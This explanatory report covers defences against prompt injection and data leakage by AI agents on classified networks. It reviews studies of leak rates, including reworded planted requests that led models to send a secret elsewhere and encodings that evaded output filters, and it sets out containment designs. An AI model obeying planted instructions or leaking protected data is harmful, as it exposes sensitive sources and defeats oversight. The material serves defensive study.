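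FlowSeal intercepts each attempt to write or share. If the assistant has read protected records and the recipient isn't approved, a separate language model compares the text with those records and allows or blocks it. When the assistant had only carefully written privacy instructions, the first attack leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items and the second 75.6%. With FlowSeal, the attacks leaked 0.5% and 2.3%. The assistant still completed 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

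Those harmless requests didn't need any protected data, so they show little about how the defence handles legitimate sharing. In a further test where the records' owner was willing to consent, the assistant completed only 32.7% of the authorised disclosures, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences, mostly because it asked for consent less often. This poor result comes from the published test closest to the job of releasing intelligence to partners.

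Shim and colleagues also replaced the model that checks the text. When the replacement blocked everything, the assistant completed none of the harmless requests, partly because nobody in the test answered when it asked for permission. When the replacement passed everything, leaks rose to 24.9%. The strict rule against writing down therefore stopped nearly all leaks but also all useful work. FlowSeal's usefulness came from a language model that decides on exceptions, which on a classified network means deciding whether to release information.

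Shim and colleagues say that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, but in Costa and colleagues' design for FIDES, ordinary code checks each tool call. FlowSeal's exceptions depend on a model. That model sees only the protected records and the proposed text, which makes it harder to manipulate. However, Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their study, so they didn't test the model against text written to hijack it.

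### Defences inside the model

Developers can also try to make the model itself refuse, which would rule out far fewer tasks. Rahman and Kim tested how well this works against leaks. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding an invented secret that its instructions allowed it to send only to one trusted server. The page contained a planted request to send the secret elsewhere.

GPT-4o refused every request that was openly suspicious, across ten types of attack. The researchers then reworded the same leak so that it looked like a routine technical step. GPT-4o leaked in 40% of trials overall, and in all of them with the two most effective wordings. Five of the six models they tested had a similar gap. They compared several defences against the reworded attacks:

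| Defence | Model | Trials that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep the secret confidential | GPT-4o | 31.9% |
| Instruction that lists forbidden actions | GPT-4o | 48.8% |
| The same list, plus a ban on sending the secret "in any form" | GPT-4o | 0% |
| None | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel for untrusted text | Llama 3.1 | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Llama 3.1 | 32.5% |
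| One model plans, another reads the page | Llama 3.1 | 0% |
| List of approved destinations | Llama 3.1 | 0% |

Repeated runs of the same test varied by about 13 points, so the differences among the defences that failed mean little. They aren't evidence, for instance, that a separate channel is worse than no defence. SecAlign stopped a standard injection in all 20 trials, so the researchers had installed it correctly, but its protection didn't extend to this kind of attack.

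The last two defences in the table succeeded by design. No rewording can get past an approved list, because the list doesn't depend on what the message says, and a model that never holds the secret can't leak it. The broad instruction also reached zero, but it failed again when the researchers removed three words, so it is a weak defence.

Rahman and Kim also built a filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret. It missed encoded versions, so they made it decode several schemes, and it then caught every message that used them. When the secret was in an encoding they had deliberately left out, it got through every time. The secret was a fixed string of characters, which is the easiest kind to search for.

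The researchers' agent made one decision per trial, had no legitimate reason to send the secret anywhere, and mostly ran on old or small models. Current models resist better on some tests. For example, all 720 attempts on Claude Code failed. New attacks were also hard to find, even against GPT-4o, where thirteen new approaches failed in all 130 trials. But once the researchers had one method that worked, trying three wordings of it gave about a 96% chance of success. The ChatGPT product leaked in none of 48 trials, although the model behind it had leaked when used directly, and the researchers couldn't tell why. If the protection comes from software around the model, the Pentagon would have it only if its own version includes that software.

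### Official and military advice

The Five Eyes guidance says organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data. It recommends separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, and tells designers to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containment over efficiency.

CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May, the day the Pentagon announced its agreements to put eight companies' AI on classified networks. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, co-wrote the guidance. The two announcements don't strictly conflict, since the guidance is general, non-binding advice. But Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced the next month, scans defence intelligence to support targeting, which is hard to call a non-sensitive task.

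Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts containment first because it expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says that designers should rely on safeguards outside the language model that constrain what the system can do. The Record quotes the agency as saying that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and that "the best we can hope for" is fewer or less harmful attacks. In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency says that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. A network that holds the names of human sources is a plausible example.

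Liav Caspi, who compared a hijacked Ask Sage to an insider stuck in a room, agrees. A veteran of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, he told Air Force Times that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so organisations should limit its impact by restricting what the assistant and its user can reach. He co-founded Legit Security, which sells security products, but governments without that commercial interest give the same advice.

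The argument against this position is that models are improving quickly, so agencies might give up useful tasks to contain a shrinking problem. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a model from four months earlier. If an attacker's attempts are independent, planting about six times as many documents could offset that improvement, but a limit on what the agent can reach doesn't weaken as the attacker plants more.

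### What the port analyst's agent could still do

The analyst's agency could keep most of what her agent does by splitting the work between two agents. A drafting agent would write the weekly summary from open-source articles and reports that coalition partners may already see, so it would have access to nothing that is secret from those partners. A research agent would read everything she is cleared for but could answer only on her screen, so it would have no way to send secrets out.

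If the adversary's article hijacked the drafting agent, the agent could search for a source in the port authority, but it would see only material the coalition is entitled to read. It could still mislead partners with a false summary, or combine releasable reports into a conclusion that nobody had cleared. The research agent could find the American-only report and tell the analyst that dredging will probably stop in May, but it couldn't tell anyone else.

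The two agents must not share a memory, folder or mailbox, because the research agent's text could then reach the drafting agent and, through it, the coalition. The analyst would still link them, because she might include in the summary what she had read about the dredging.

With label rules, she could use a single agent instead. It could write the summary from releasable material in one session and do research in another, with a fresh context window. If it opened the American-only report while drafting, the software would block the release and send the draft to a disclosure officer. The officer would see which report had caused the block and could compare it with the draft, which is much quicker than tracing every sentence to its source.

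Neither arrangement would let the agent do everything the analyst might want. If she asked it to tell partners as much as possible about the dredging without exposing the source, it would need both the American-only report and a way to send its answer, so a person would have to decide what to release, sentence by sentence. Both arrangements would also fail if somebody had mistakenly marked the secret report as releasable.
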